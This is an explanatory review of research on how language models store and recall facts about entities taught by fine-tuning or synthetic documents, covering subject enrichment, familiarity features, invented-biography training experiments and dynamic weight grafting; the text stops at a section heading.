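# How language models represent entities learned only through fine-tuning or synthetic documents

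## How a model represents an entity it knows, and what it means to teach it a new one

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, after which it can complete sentences about many people, places, works and things. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of texts. People use it, for example, to give the model a particular tone of voice or to teach it facts that the pretraining text lacked.

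Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how a model processes the name of a *pretrained entity*, one that it learned about in pretraining. The model adds facts about the entity to its internal representation of the name, and its internal activity also indicates that the name is familiar, whatever those facts are. Researchers know much less about a *taught entity*, which is a person, place, work or thing, invented or real but new, that the model first encounters in training after pretraining. A fine-tuned model may answer questions about a taught entity correctly, but it can produce those answers in more than one way, and the answers alone don't show which it used. Companies fine-tune models to bring them up to date, and safety researchers train models on invented facts to study or control the models' beliefs. Both need to know whether the result resembles ordinary knowledge or a memorised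 phrase.

### The parts of a model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. An unusual surname may be split into four or five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers.

Each layer has two parts. One is attention, which moves information between positions. At every token, it weights the earlier tokens and copies information from some of them. It consists of many heads that run in parallel, each with its own pattern of weights. Attention can't use later tokens, so the last token of a name is the first position that can draw on the whole name.

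The feedforward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately and seems to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with the Golden Gate Bridge. One unit in the MLP responds to the bridge, and a strong weight connects it to an output that represents "in San Francisco", so activating the unit also activates the location. This example is simplified, because real models represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many of them.

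Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there before, so for token *i* at layer *ℓ*:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where *a* is the output of attention and *m* the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

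### How a model recalls a fact it knows

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and the somewhat larger GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple". It used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model already got right, and found three steps.

The work starts on the last token of "Beats Music". Across the early and middle layers, the vector there fills up with information about the company, a process known as *subject enrichment*. To measure it, Geva and colleagues took the vector at some layer and converted it into vocabulary as if it had come out of the final layer. They kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens and checked how many appeared in a set of uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share that appeared is the *attributes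 rate*:

attributes rate = (top-scoring tokens that are also in the Wikipedia set) ÷ (all top-scoring tokens)

At the last token of the name, the attributes rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50%. The raw token vectors of the name, averaged before any layer has acted on them, reach only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. From "Iron Man" GPT-2 yields "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark"; from "Joe Montana" GPT-J yields "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". From "Sukarno", Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 yields "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So the rate measures whether the name brings up related words, which is a looser test than whether the model has the facts right. Zeroing the MLP outputs in ten consecutive early layers reduced the rate by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

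Meanwhile, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues showed this by blocking attention from the last position to the words outside the company's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the name cut it by up to 60%, and this drop came in later layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the company.

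The last step is *attribute extraction*, in which attention heads in the upper layers use the relation, now present at the last position, to select one attribute from the enriched name. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one layer's attention output at the last position had the final answer as its top token. With the name blocked, that fell to 30.2%. The heads have to select the answer because it ranked on average only about 1,000th in the name's own vector, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. When the researchers fed the heads an early, unenriched version of the name, extraction dropped by up to half. Extraction therefore depends on enrichment, and one would want to find the same dependence in a taught entity.

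The later paper *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the same leading role for early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. Weak MLP enrichment of a taught entity in a Qwen model may therefore just be normal for that model.

The bigger complication comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), in which Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can give a particular fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process Merkel's name and replaced the activity in the others with activity from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the replaced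 layers.

Across 2,000 prompts per model, the representation of the name was ready by about layer 5 of 32 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, and these were often not consecutive. 33% of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. For about 80% of facts in both models, the search also found a longer, deeper set of layers that worked equally well. Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether a model ever uses these alternatives when nobody intervenes on it. Still, the results complicate any claim that a taught fact is stored in one particular layer, because most ordinary facts need several.

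A model has to combine the tokens of a name into one unit before it can attach facts to it. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a sign of this in two Llama models. In the early layers, the last token of a known name rapidly loses information about which tokens make up the name, as though the model had replaced them with a representation of the entity. They tested only entities that the models knew, so it remains an open question whether the same happens with fictional towns or obscure people.

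### The familiarity signal

Recognising a name is separate from recalling facts about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features inside Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They prompted each model for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

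They then used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature's separation score was the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse for an unknown-entity feature. They ranked features by their lowest score across entity types, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one fires on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan", and the same pair separates *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men".

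Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which the pretraining text ends. The known-entity feature fired on 6% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 22% in Gemma 2 9B and 13.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature fired on 53%, 55% and 76%, respectively. The unknown-entity feature fired more often in all three models, as expected, but neither feature separates known from unknown names reliably. In the Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature did not fire on nearly half of the titles. The researchers acknowledge that some titles may have leaked into the pretraining text, and many song titles are also ordinary phrases. These figures are a useful baseline for taught entities because they show how the features respond to real names that the model hasn't been taught.

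Other measurements suggest that familiarity comes in degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes to tell real Polish names from fabricated ones in twelve models. The probe's score also rose with an entity's popularity on Wikipedia in models adapted to Polish, but barely did in the others. Two of the adapted models could be compared with their versions from before the extra pretraining on Polish text, and in both, the link with popularity was clearly stronger afterwards. So further training after the original pretraining can change the signal, at least when there is a lot of further training.

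It is harder to tell whether the model *uses* the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question about unknown entities. The extraction heads also attended less to the name, which hints that a model could hold facts about a taught entity but fail to retrieve them because the name registers as unfamiliar. But those increases were very large. When Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, set the same feature to a high value within its natural range, refusals and admissions of ignorance rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

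They also compared questions that use an entity's common name with questions that use a rare alias. The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The activations at the name therefore matter a good deal, but this feature appears to reflect familiarity more than it controls recall.

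### Ways of teaching an entity, and kinds of entity to teach

The simplest method is to train on question-answer pairs. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) trained a small Llama model on four pairs for each of 16,000 famous people, such as a question about the person's birth date and its answer. Another method uses a fixed set of templates, written like a short biography or film article, and a program inserts each entity's name and attributes. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) combined five article templates with five question-answer templates to teach 1,000 sets of film facts at a time. The most elaborate method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of varied documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents for a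 single claim.

The format of the training text strongly affects what a model retains. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models and found question-answer pairs far more effective than encyclopedia-style articles. When they trained a model on the text of 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, it correctly answered only 11% of exam questions on them. This result is compatible with the success of synthetic documents, since Zhao and colleagues worked with small datasets and Slocum and colleagues found variety among the documents to be a key ingredient. But when a model fails to recall an entity it was taught, the training text may be the cause.

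The entities differ as much as the methods do.

| Kind | Example | What the model brings to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | A computer-generated film title or actor (Nief and colleagues) | Associations of the name's fragments and of the type of thing it seems to be |
| Random alias for a real person | "sjdhf" in place of a historical figure (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Next to nothing |
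| Real entity from after the cutoff | The 2024 Southeast Asia heat wave (Zhao and colleagues) | Knowledge of the places and people involved, perhaps some leaked mentions |
| New fact about a known entity | Keanu Reeves in the cast of *The Departed* (Nief and colleagues) | Full enrichment, familiarity, and often an older fact that conflicts |

The last row is strictly a taught fact and not a taught entity, but studies often mix the two. Nief and colleagues present their main results for invented films with real actors, so their test prompts open with a name that the model has known all along. Enrichment at such a name could mean adding one more item to a full shelf. With "sjdhf" the model has to build the shelf, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose random aliases precisely to remove any help from pretraining. (Nief and colleagues did get similar results with invented actors.)

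Invented names are also imperfect stand-ins for real names a model doesn't know. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a measure of how activity spreads across neurons in Bielik, a family of Polish models. The measure separates famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, but it also partly separates obscure real names from fabricated ones, scoring 0.70–0.82 where 0.5 is chance. Neither of these last two groups should be familiar to the model, so some of the difference between them probably comes from how the names look.

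Plausibility also matters when a model learns new facts about known things. Slocum and colleagues planted claims ranging from believable recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. The believable claims mostly held up under questioning and resembled genuine knowledge when probed, while the absurd ones were brittle and left distinguishable marks in the activations. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that accuracy differed little whether fine-tuning taught facts about real-world entities or about a persona for the model to adopt. Their result concerns only answers, and a model could answer equally well about two kinds of entity while representing them quite differently.

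### Four tests of a taught entity

For a taught entity to count as comparable to a pretrained one, it should pass four tests.

1. **Its attributes are present at the name.** A researcher who decodes the residual stream at the name's last token should find the taught attributes there, either by Geva and colleagues' conversion into vocabulary or with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. The comparison has to include untaught names of the same type, because almost any made-up film title will call up words about films.

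2. **The name carries the familiarity signal.** After fine-tuning, the taught name should move away from untaught names of the same construction and towards names from pretraining. This can come apart from having the facts: a model might register a name it has met many times and still have little to say about it.

3. **Later layers use what is at the name.** A probe can find information that plays no part in the answer, so this test needs an intervention, such as blocking attention to the name or replacing what is there. There is a live alternative to rule out. Nief and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can also retrieve a taught fact at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, even when the name carries none of the new information.

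4. **The knowledge works in reversed, combined and indirect questions.** A model trained only on "A is B" often cannot say who B is (the *reversal curse*), and a *two-hop question*, such as one about the birth city of someone's spouse, needs two facts joined together. Indirect questions never mention the fact at all. Having taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Zhao and colleagues found that models were generally poor at using taught facts in multi-step reasoning, even facts that they could state when asked directly. The fair yardstick is the same model's score on comparable questions about pretrained entities, which may itself be well short of perfect.

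## Models trained from scratch on invented people

If a large model can output Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question and its answer. The pretraining text is usually too large to check. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a population, generating every sentence about these people, and training a small model only on those sentences. They then know how often each fact appeared and in what words.

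Most of these invented people are pretrained entities, because they appear in the model's first round of training. The experiments are still relevant to taught entities, because they isolate the kind of text that makes a model attach facts to a name. A few experiments also add more people through fine-tuning, and those people are taught entities.

### Memorised biographies, unanswered questions

Most of this work uses a test bed from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people, combining 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where they worked. A program turned each profile into six sentences, each picked from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born in Princeton in October 1996, studied communications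 at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

In the basic version, each person had a single biography. The sentences always came in the same order, and only the first contained the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model on these biographies until it had essentially memorised them. Given the text of a biography up to a fact, the model predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time.

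They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on everyone's biography, and fine-tuning had taught it the question-and-answer format. To answer a question about a held-out person, it only had to retrieve a fact it had already memorised.

The model mostly failed to answer questions about held-out people. It got 9.7% right with the best fine-tuning settings, although full fine-tuning made it nearly perfect on the people whose questions it had trained on. The 9.7% overstates its ability, because much of it came from birth dates (33% correct), which always came directly after the name in the biographies. A 682-million-parameter model, with almost 7,000 parameters per person, also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Forgetting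 during fine-tuning is not the main explanation either, since LoRA, which changes the model much less, helped only slightly.

### How varied text changes the result

A model trained on the basic biographies can learn to predict facts about a person without using the name. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so these two facts together almost always identify one person among 100,000. By the time the model has to predict Anya's employer, it has already seen her birth date and birth city, and it can predict the employer from those alone. That is enough to recite the biography, but it doesn't help the model answer a question that contains only her name.

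Allen-Zhu and Li changed the text in several ways and repeated the whole procedure each time.

Five biographies per person, with different wording but the same order of facts, raised accuracy on held-out people from 9.7% to 41%. Translating biographies into French gave a similar gain, to about 40%. Shuffling the sentences of a single biography lowered accuracy slightly, to 4.4%. Each person still had only one order, so the model could rely on whichever facts came earlier, and the birth date no longer had a fixed place next to the name. Five different shuffles of the same six sentences raised accuracy to 70%, and five biographies that differed in both wording and order raised it to 96.6%.

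The effect also appears in newer architectures. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) used 120,000 invented people and asked models to complete biographies in unfamiliar wording. With one training biography per person, Pythia-160M completed 2.7% of the facts exactly and Qwen2.5-0.5B completed 2.9%. With five biographies, the figures were 81.3% and 83.4%.

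Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation, derived for a one-layer model, in which the attention a word receives depends on how much it narrows down the answer. If a phrase about someone's studies appears with only a few people, it helps to predict the answer and attracts attention. Once it appears with many people and many answers, it predicts very little, and the model has to rely on the name. In their one-layer models, words that appeared with a wider range of answers did get less attention, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

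### When the facts become readable from the name

Accuracy on questions shows that storage has changed, but not how. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained two kinds of probe on the frozen models. Both read the final layer and allow a small adjustment to the token embeddings, so they are nearly linear.

The first probe moves through a biography from left to right, stopping just before each of the six facts to predict all the facts still to come. If it can predict the employer at the first stop, when the model has read little more than the name, the model must have linked the employer to the person. If it can do so only just before the employer appears, the model may be relying on the facts between the name and the employer.

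With the basic biographies, this probe predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time until the token right before the employer, where it was correct nearly 100% of the time. The table compares accuracy on questions with how well the probe could read the birth city at the first stop. Guessing the most common value would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Text about each person | Questions answered, held-out people | Birth city readable at the first stop |
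|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| One biography, shuffled once | 4.4% | 19.2% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 44.6% |
| One wording, five shuffles | 70% | 58.0% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% | 100% |

The 19.2% in the second row is close to what one would expect if the name carried no information. The birth city comes first in one in six shuffled biographies, which puts the first stop directly before the answer. Those cases plus correct guesses on the rest add up to about 19%.

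The probe also shows why full names help. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every "she" in the basic biographies with the person's full name, the birth city became readable at the first stop 52.1% of the time instead of 5.9%. With five wordings in a fixed order, the same change raised the figure for the employer from 5.5% to 98.1%. Repeating the name puts it next to every fact, so the model no longer has to attend back past the other facts to reach it.

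The second probe gives the model only a full name, without the biography, between a start marker and an end marker. It then tries to predict the person's attributes from the activity at the end marker. Across the different kinds of text, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning on questions works only if pretraining has already tied the facts to the name.

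This is good evidence that the facts are present once the model has read the name, which is the first of the four tests for a taught entity. It is weaker evidence of subject enrichment as Geva and colleagues described it. Both probes read the last layer at a token after the name, so they can't show whether the facts built up on the name itself in the early and middle layers. Allen-Zhu and Li also didn't alter the activity at the name to see whether the answers changed. Their evidence that the model uses what the probe finds is that the two accuracies rise and fall together.

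A model may also fail to answer a question because it cannot retrieve a fact it has stored. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned an already pretrained model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model almost always completed that sentence correctly but scored zero on the list form "- Capital of X:". A second model received the same training on these capitals but had earlier been trained on several ways of asking about other countries. It scored 97.7% on the list form, which neither model had seen.

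Jang and colleagues then repaired the first model without further training. They copied its activity at the last token of a successful prompt into the failing one, which raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. Replacing the activity at the country's name had no effect, so the problem was at the end of the prompt.

The two results are compatible. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had trained on questions in the same format about 50,000 people, so an unfamiliar format can't explain its failure, and their probes found the facts missing. In Jang and colleagues' sentences, the name is always right beside the fact, so the model has no other clue to use. But the comparison means that a fine-tuned model may fail to answer a question about a taught entity either because the fact is missing at the name or because the fact is there but the question's wording doesn't bring it out.

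### The celebrity effect

Real text may include thousands of pages about a famous actor and only one about a local official. To imitate this imbalance, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people, the "celebrities", each with five reworded and reshuffled biographies. The original 100,000 kept one shuffled biography each. The researchers trained a model on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only, and tested it on questions about the original group.

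Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes showed that the facts about these people also moved towards their names. The varied text therefore seems to teach the model to store facts under names generally, including for people with only one biography.

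This is the most encouraging result here for taught entities, since any large pretrained model has read varied text about many people. But the effect did not occur when ordinary English text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrity biographies, and it was weaker when the two groups' biographies differed in format, such as when only one group's sentences were shuffled. Pretraining may therefore help less when a fine-tuning document is written in an unusual style.

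Questions can partly substitute for varied biographies if the model sees them early enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography. The model first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the same people, and only later the biographies of the rest and how to answer questions about them. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) repeated this mixed training on models of 20 to 210 million parameters, which scored around 80% on unseen questions. These models learned to answer questions about frequently repeated people sooner, but by the end of training they did nearly as well on the others.

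### Three phases of learning

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly examined finished models, while Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked learning during training in *How do language models learn facts?*. Their model had 44 million parameters, and their default dataset described 64,000 invented people. They reworded and reshuffled the biographies every time and repeated the full name in every sentence, so the model had the kind of text from which models can learn to recall facts. For each person, they also held back some of the templates and tested the model only on those, so it could not score well by reciting a sentence from training.

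Learning went through three phases. The model first picked up general statistics, such as which cities can follow "is a native of" and how often. Its performance then stalled at the score of an ideal predictor that knows all of these statistics but nothing about any individual. After this plateau, it began to learn who was born where.

The length of the plateau depended mainly on the number of people. For a population of *N*, it ended after roughly

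steps = 0.43 × N^0.81

which gives about 3,400 of the 16,000 training steps for 64,000 people. Doubling the population makes the plateau about 75% longer.

The model kept changing during the plateau, although its score stayed flat. Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a model at various stages, then trained new models from scratch, each made to use the attention patterns of one saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau entirely. Very early patterns, from 500 or 1,000 steps, were worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the model attends to the words that indicate the type of fact and neglects the name. Attention from the position of the answer to the name gradually increases over the plateau. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found the same sequence in a different synthetic task,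 with attention improving gradually before the sudden drop in error.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the stall to how training corrects errors. When the model mispredicts "Shanghai", a correction passes back through whatever the model attended to. Until the model attends to the name, most of that correction goes to irrelevant words, and the layers that process the name learn very little. Once it does, corrections reach the name directly and facts accumulate there. On this account, the extraction step comes first and makes enrichment possible. A large pretrained model already has the extraction step, so learning a taught entity should not stall in this way. Zucchet and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on one group of people after another. Later groups were easier to learn, until the shrinking learning rate interfered.

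Uneven exposure shortens the plateau. When some people appeared much more often than others, the model learned sooner that facts depend on names, but it then learned the rare people slowly. The best compromise was to train on a small group first and then switch to everyone. For 128,000 people, this warm-up gave 94.9% accuracy. To check that the gain didn't come from having fewer people to learn, Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on only 83,000 people. It learned them almost perfectly, which amounts to 63.3% of the full population.

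### Adding new people by fine-tuning

Zucchet and colleagues next took the model trained on biographies of 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 16,000 new ones. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With continued training, the model eventually learned about them. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped restore the lost knowledge but did not prevent the early drop.

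Fine-tuning on new people is difficult partly because the model already gives confident wrong answers about them. Once it starts to learn facts about individuals, it also gives such answers about people who were not in its training data, and fine-tuning has to undo these before it can teach the right ones. However, the model was less confident about unknown people than about known ones, so its outputs show a simple form of familiarity.

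Fine-tuning worked much better on people the model already knew. In a separate run with 128,000 people, 8,000 of them celebrities, the model had learned only about half of the facts about the other 120,000. Fine-tuning on those people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse. Teaching a model more about a name it already represents seems to do less damage than teaching it a new name.

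Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning on new people, and they reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention. They concluded that learning about new people corrupts the facts stored in the feedforward layers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which Zucchet co-authored, revises that account by showing that much of the lost knowledge can still be in the model.

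In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on two groups of invented people whose facts came from separate lists, so the two groups might, for example, come from different sets of cities. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose facts all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. The first group never reappeared in training, so the recovered knowledge must have survived the collapse.

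Recall of the old facts collapses early in fine-tuning because training on the new people pushes the model towards the same set of answers. This shifts the internal representations of the old facts together in one direction, and the model favours the new answers over the old ones. The differences between those representations, which encode who goes with which city, stay largely intact. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained. That decline is real forgetting, caused by changes specific to each fact.

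This probably doesn't explain all of the earlier result. When Palit and colleagues drew the newcomers' facts from both lists, they saw only slow, steady forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues appear to have drawn old and new people's facts from the same lists, but their model collapsed quickly.

### Which questions unlock stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that training a model on questions about some people can enable it to retrieve facts it has learned about others. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves conditions under which this must happen in a much simplified model.

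In their model, pretraining stores each fact through the phrases that expressed it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning then has to connect the question format to those phrases. The fine-tuning examples don't have to repeat every fact, but together they must cover enough of the phrases. With that coverage, the language model can also answer questions about people it saw no questions about during fine-tuning, but without it, the model may be unable to retrieve facts it has stored.

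Let *R* be the number of phrases that the language offers for a relation, *K* the number of phrases in which pretraining stated each well-documented fact, and *n* the number of such facts in the fine-tuning questions. With enough questions, the error rate on the remaining facts is at most

R × exp(−n K² / 2R²)

Suppose there are 50 phrases and pretraining used five of them for each fact. With 2,000 questions, the bound is about 0.2%. If pretraining used only one phrase per fact, the same guarantee takes 50,000 questions. Another result shows that the error rate can stay above a fixed level when *nK/R* is too small. The proof requires many more questions for low-rank fine-tuning, a simplified relative of LoRA. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where LoRA generally did better than full fine-tuning, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of questions, which may be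 far more than necessary.

The proof requires strong assumptions. The model has one attention layer and one MLP, and the second half of the MLP is fixed in advance. The model has no information about word order. Token embeddings are at right angles to one another, so no two names or words resemble each other, and the embeddings must be very large compared with the number of facts. There is only one relation, and each name, phrase and answer is a single token. Training follows a particular learning rate schedule.

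Xu and Chen's most important simplification for this topic is that each sentence in their data contains a name, a phrase and one fact, so the model has no earlier facts to use in place of the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's basic version had about 50 templates per fact, one biography per person and questions about 50,000 people. The formula gives an error of about 0.2% for those numbers, but the actual model got about 90% of the questions wrong. The theory therefore describes how fine-tuning lets a model retrieve facts that are already tied to a name, but doesn't cover the failure to tie them to the name in the first place.

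Xu and Chen's tests on real architectures gave results in the direction the theory predicts. A GPT-2 model that they trained on films and their directors answered more questions about unseen films when pretraining had used more phrasings and fine-tuning had covered more films. Llama-3.2-1B, which they only fine-tuned, correctly answered 26.4% of questions about capitals after training on well-known places and 20.9% after training on obscure ones. The difference is modest, and well-known and obscure places differ in other ways besides how many phrasings people have used to write about them.

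### From small models to large ones

The 2023 results are out of date as a description of what language models can do. They come from models with a few hundred million parameters at most, trained only on biographies. The starkest failure occurs only when the training text contains one account of each person, always in the same order, and such text hardly exists outside the laboratory. Part of Allen-Zhu and Li's advice to developers has also become normal practice. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes rewording fact-rich text as something developers already do. Researchers still use the invented biographies as a test bed. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) uses up to 100,000 of them to study models that run the same layers several times.

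The causal claim carries over best. The experimenters changed only the text, so they could show more cleanly than any study of a finished commercial model could that varied text causes a model to link facts to names. This is a good reason to expect that an entity taught through many differently worded documents will end up closer to a pretrained one than an entity taught through a single repeated paragraph will.

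These effects may differ in size in large pretrained models. Before fine-tuning, a large model already has circuits for recalling facts and has read about a huge number of celebrities, so it may need far less variety in the new text than a model trained from scratch. But the small models had no other text competing with the biographies. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* mixed invented biographies into a larger body of other text and found that training for longer barely helped when the biographies made up only a small share. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as that share shrank.

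Invented people's attributes are also unusually arbitrary. Anya Briar Forger's name gives no clue to her employer, and with only 400 first names for 100,000 people, about 250 of them are called Anya. Real names are more informative, which can change the outcome. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on new facts about two kinds of entity. With invented people who had random attributes, the model's older knowledge collapsed and then recovered, much as in the small models. With real products whose manufacturers it had not learned, the older knowledge never recovered during training. A car's name is a clue to its maker, so the push towards a certain kind of answer stays useful and the model keeps it. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, so training had not erased them. Results from invented people alone would have wrongly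 suggested that the older knowledge would recover during training on real products.

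## Swapping in fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens to find where a taught fact is retrieved

Developers usually teach new facts to a model that can already recall facts, and fine-tuning can change how it does so in more than one place. In the *enrichment pathway*, fine-tuning changes how the model processes the name, so that the name's vector comes to contain the new fact. This resembles what Geva and colleagues found for pretrained entities. In the *recall pathway*, the name's vector doesn't contain the new fact, and the model looks it up only at the last token of the prompt.

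Nief and colleagues developed dynamic weight grafting to distinguish these pathways. They keep copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning and switch between them partway through a prompt. An earlier version of their paper is titled *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025). The work is the most direct test of enrichment for taught facts, although most of its evidence concerns new facts about actors the model may already know.

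### Why activation patching falls short

Researchers usually use activation patching to locate knowledge in a model. They run the model on two prompts, copy the vector at one token and layer from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) used patching and related tests on pretrained facts such as the capital of France. Patching at the entity's token in the early layers succeeded 90–100% of the time. The answer clearly depends on the vector at that token, but the vector need not contain "Paris" yet. An early vector at "France" identifies the country, so replacing it with another country's vector amounts to changing the question. The model could still retrieve the capital entirely in the later layers.

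The vector at layer 12 also contains the output of every earlier layer, and patching transfers all of it. If the answer changes, layer 12 may have retrieved the fact, or layer 5 may have retrieved it and layer 12 just passed it on. Patching also overwrites whatever the receiving run had computed at that position, which may include information it needed to retrieve the fact later.

Grafting replaces a layer's computation and leaves its input alone. If *x* is the vector that reaches a layer and *f* is what the layer computes from it, then the layer's output changes as follows:

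original model: x + f_pre(x)

with the graft: x + f_ft(x)

Here "pre" stands for the pretrained weights and "ft" for the fine-tuned ones. All of *x* is kept. If the taught fact appears in the output only after the swap, the fine-tuned weights at the chosen tokens caused it to appear.

### One prompt, two sets of weights

Earlier grafting methods chose a set of weights and used it for the whole prompt. Nief and colleagues let the choice vary from token to token. For a component *c*, which can be a whole layer or a single weight matrix, and a token position *t*, the model uses

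θ_c(t) = θ_c^pre if γ_c(t) = 0

θ_c(t) = θ_c^ft if γ_c(t) = 1

where γ is a mask of zeros and ones that the researcher sets.

One of the invented films is *The Goal*, a 2008 horror film set in the fictional town of Bettymouth and starring the real actors Molly Hagan and Patrick Dempsey. After fine-tuning, the model should predict "Patrick" after "Molly Hagan starred in a movie with".

The model processes the prompt one token at a time, and at each token it stores vectors called keys and values, which let later tokens attend back to it. Suppose the researcher grafts only the name, so that the fine-tuned weights process "Molly Hagan" and store its keys and values, and the original weights take over from "starred" onwards. The original weights never learned about *The Goal*, so if the model still outputs "Patrick", the fine-tuned weights must have stored information at the name that the original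 weights can use.

Now suppose the researcher grafts only the last token, so the original weights process everything up to "movie" and the fine-tuned weights process "with". If the model outputs "Patrick" this time, the new fact can't have been retrieved at the entity's name, because the weights that processed the name never learned the fact.

The grafted positions also use the fine-tuned token embeddings, which are the vectors fed into the first layer. Successful grafting at the name therefore doesn't prove that the early and middle layers enriched its representation, because some of the new information could have come from the embeddings.

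### The films, the models and the score

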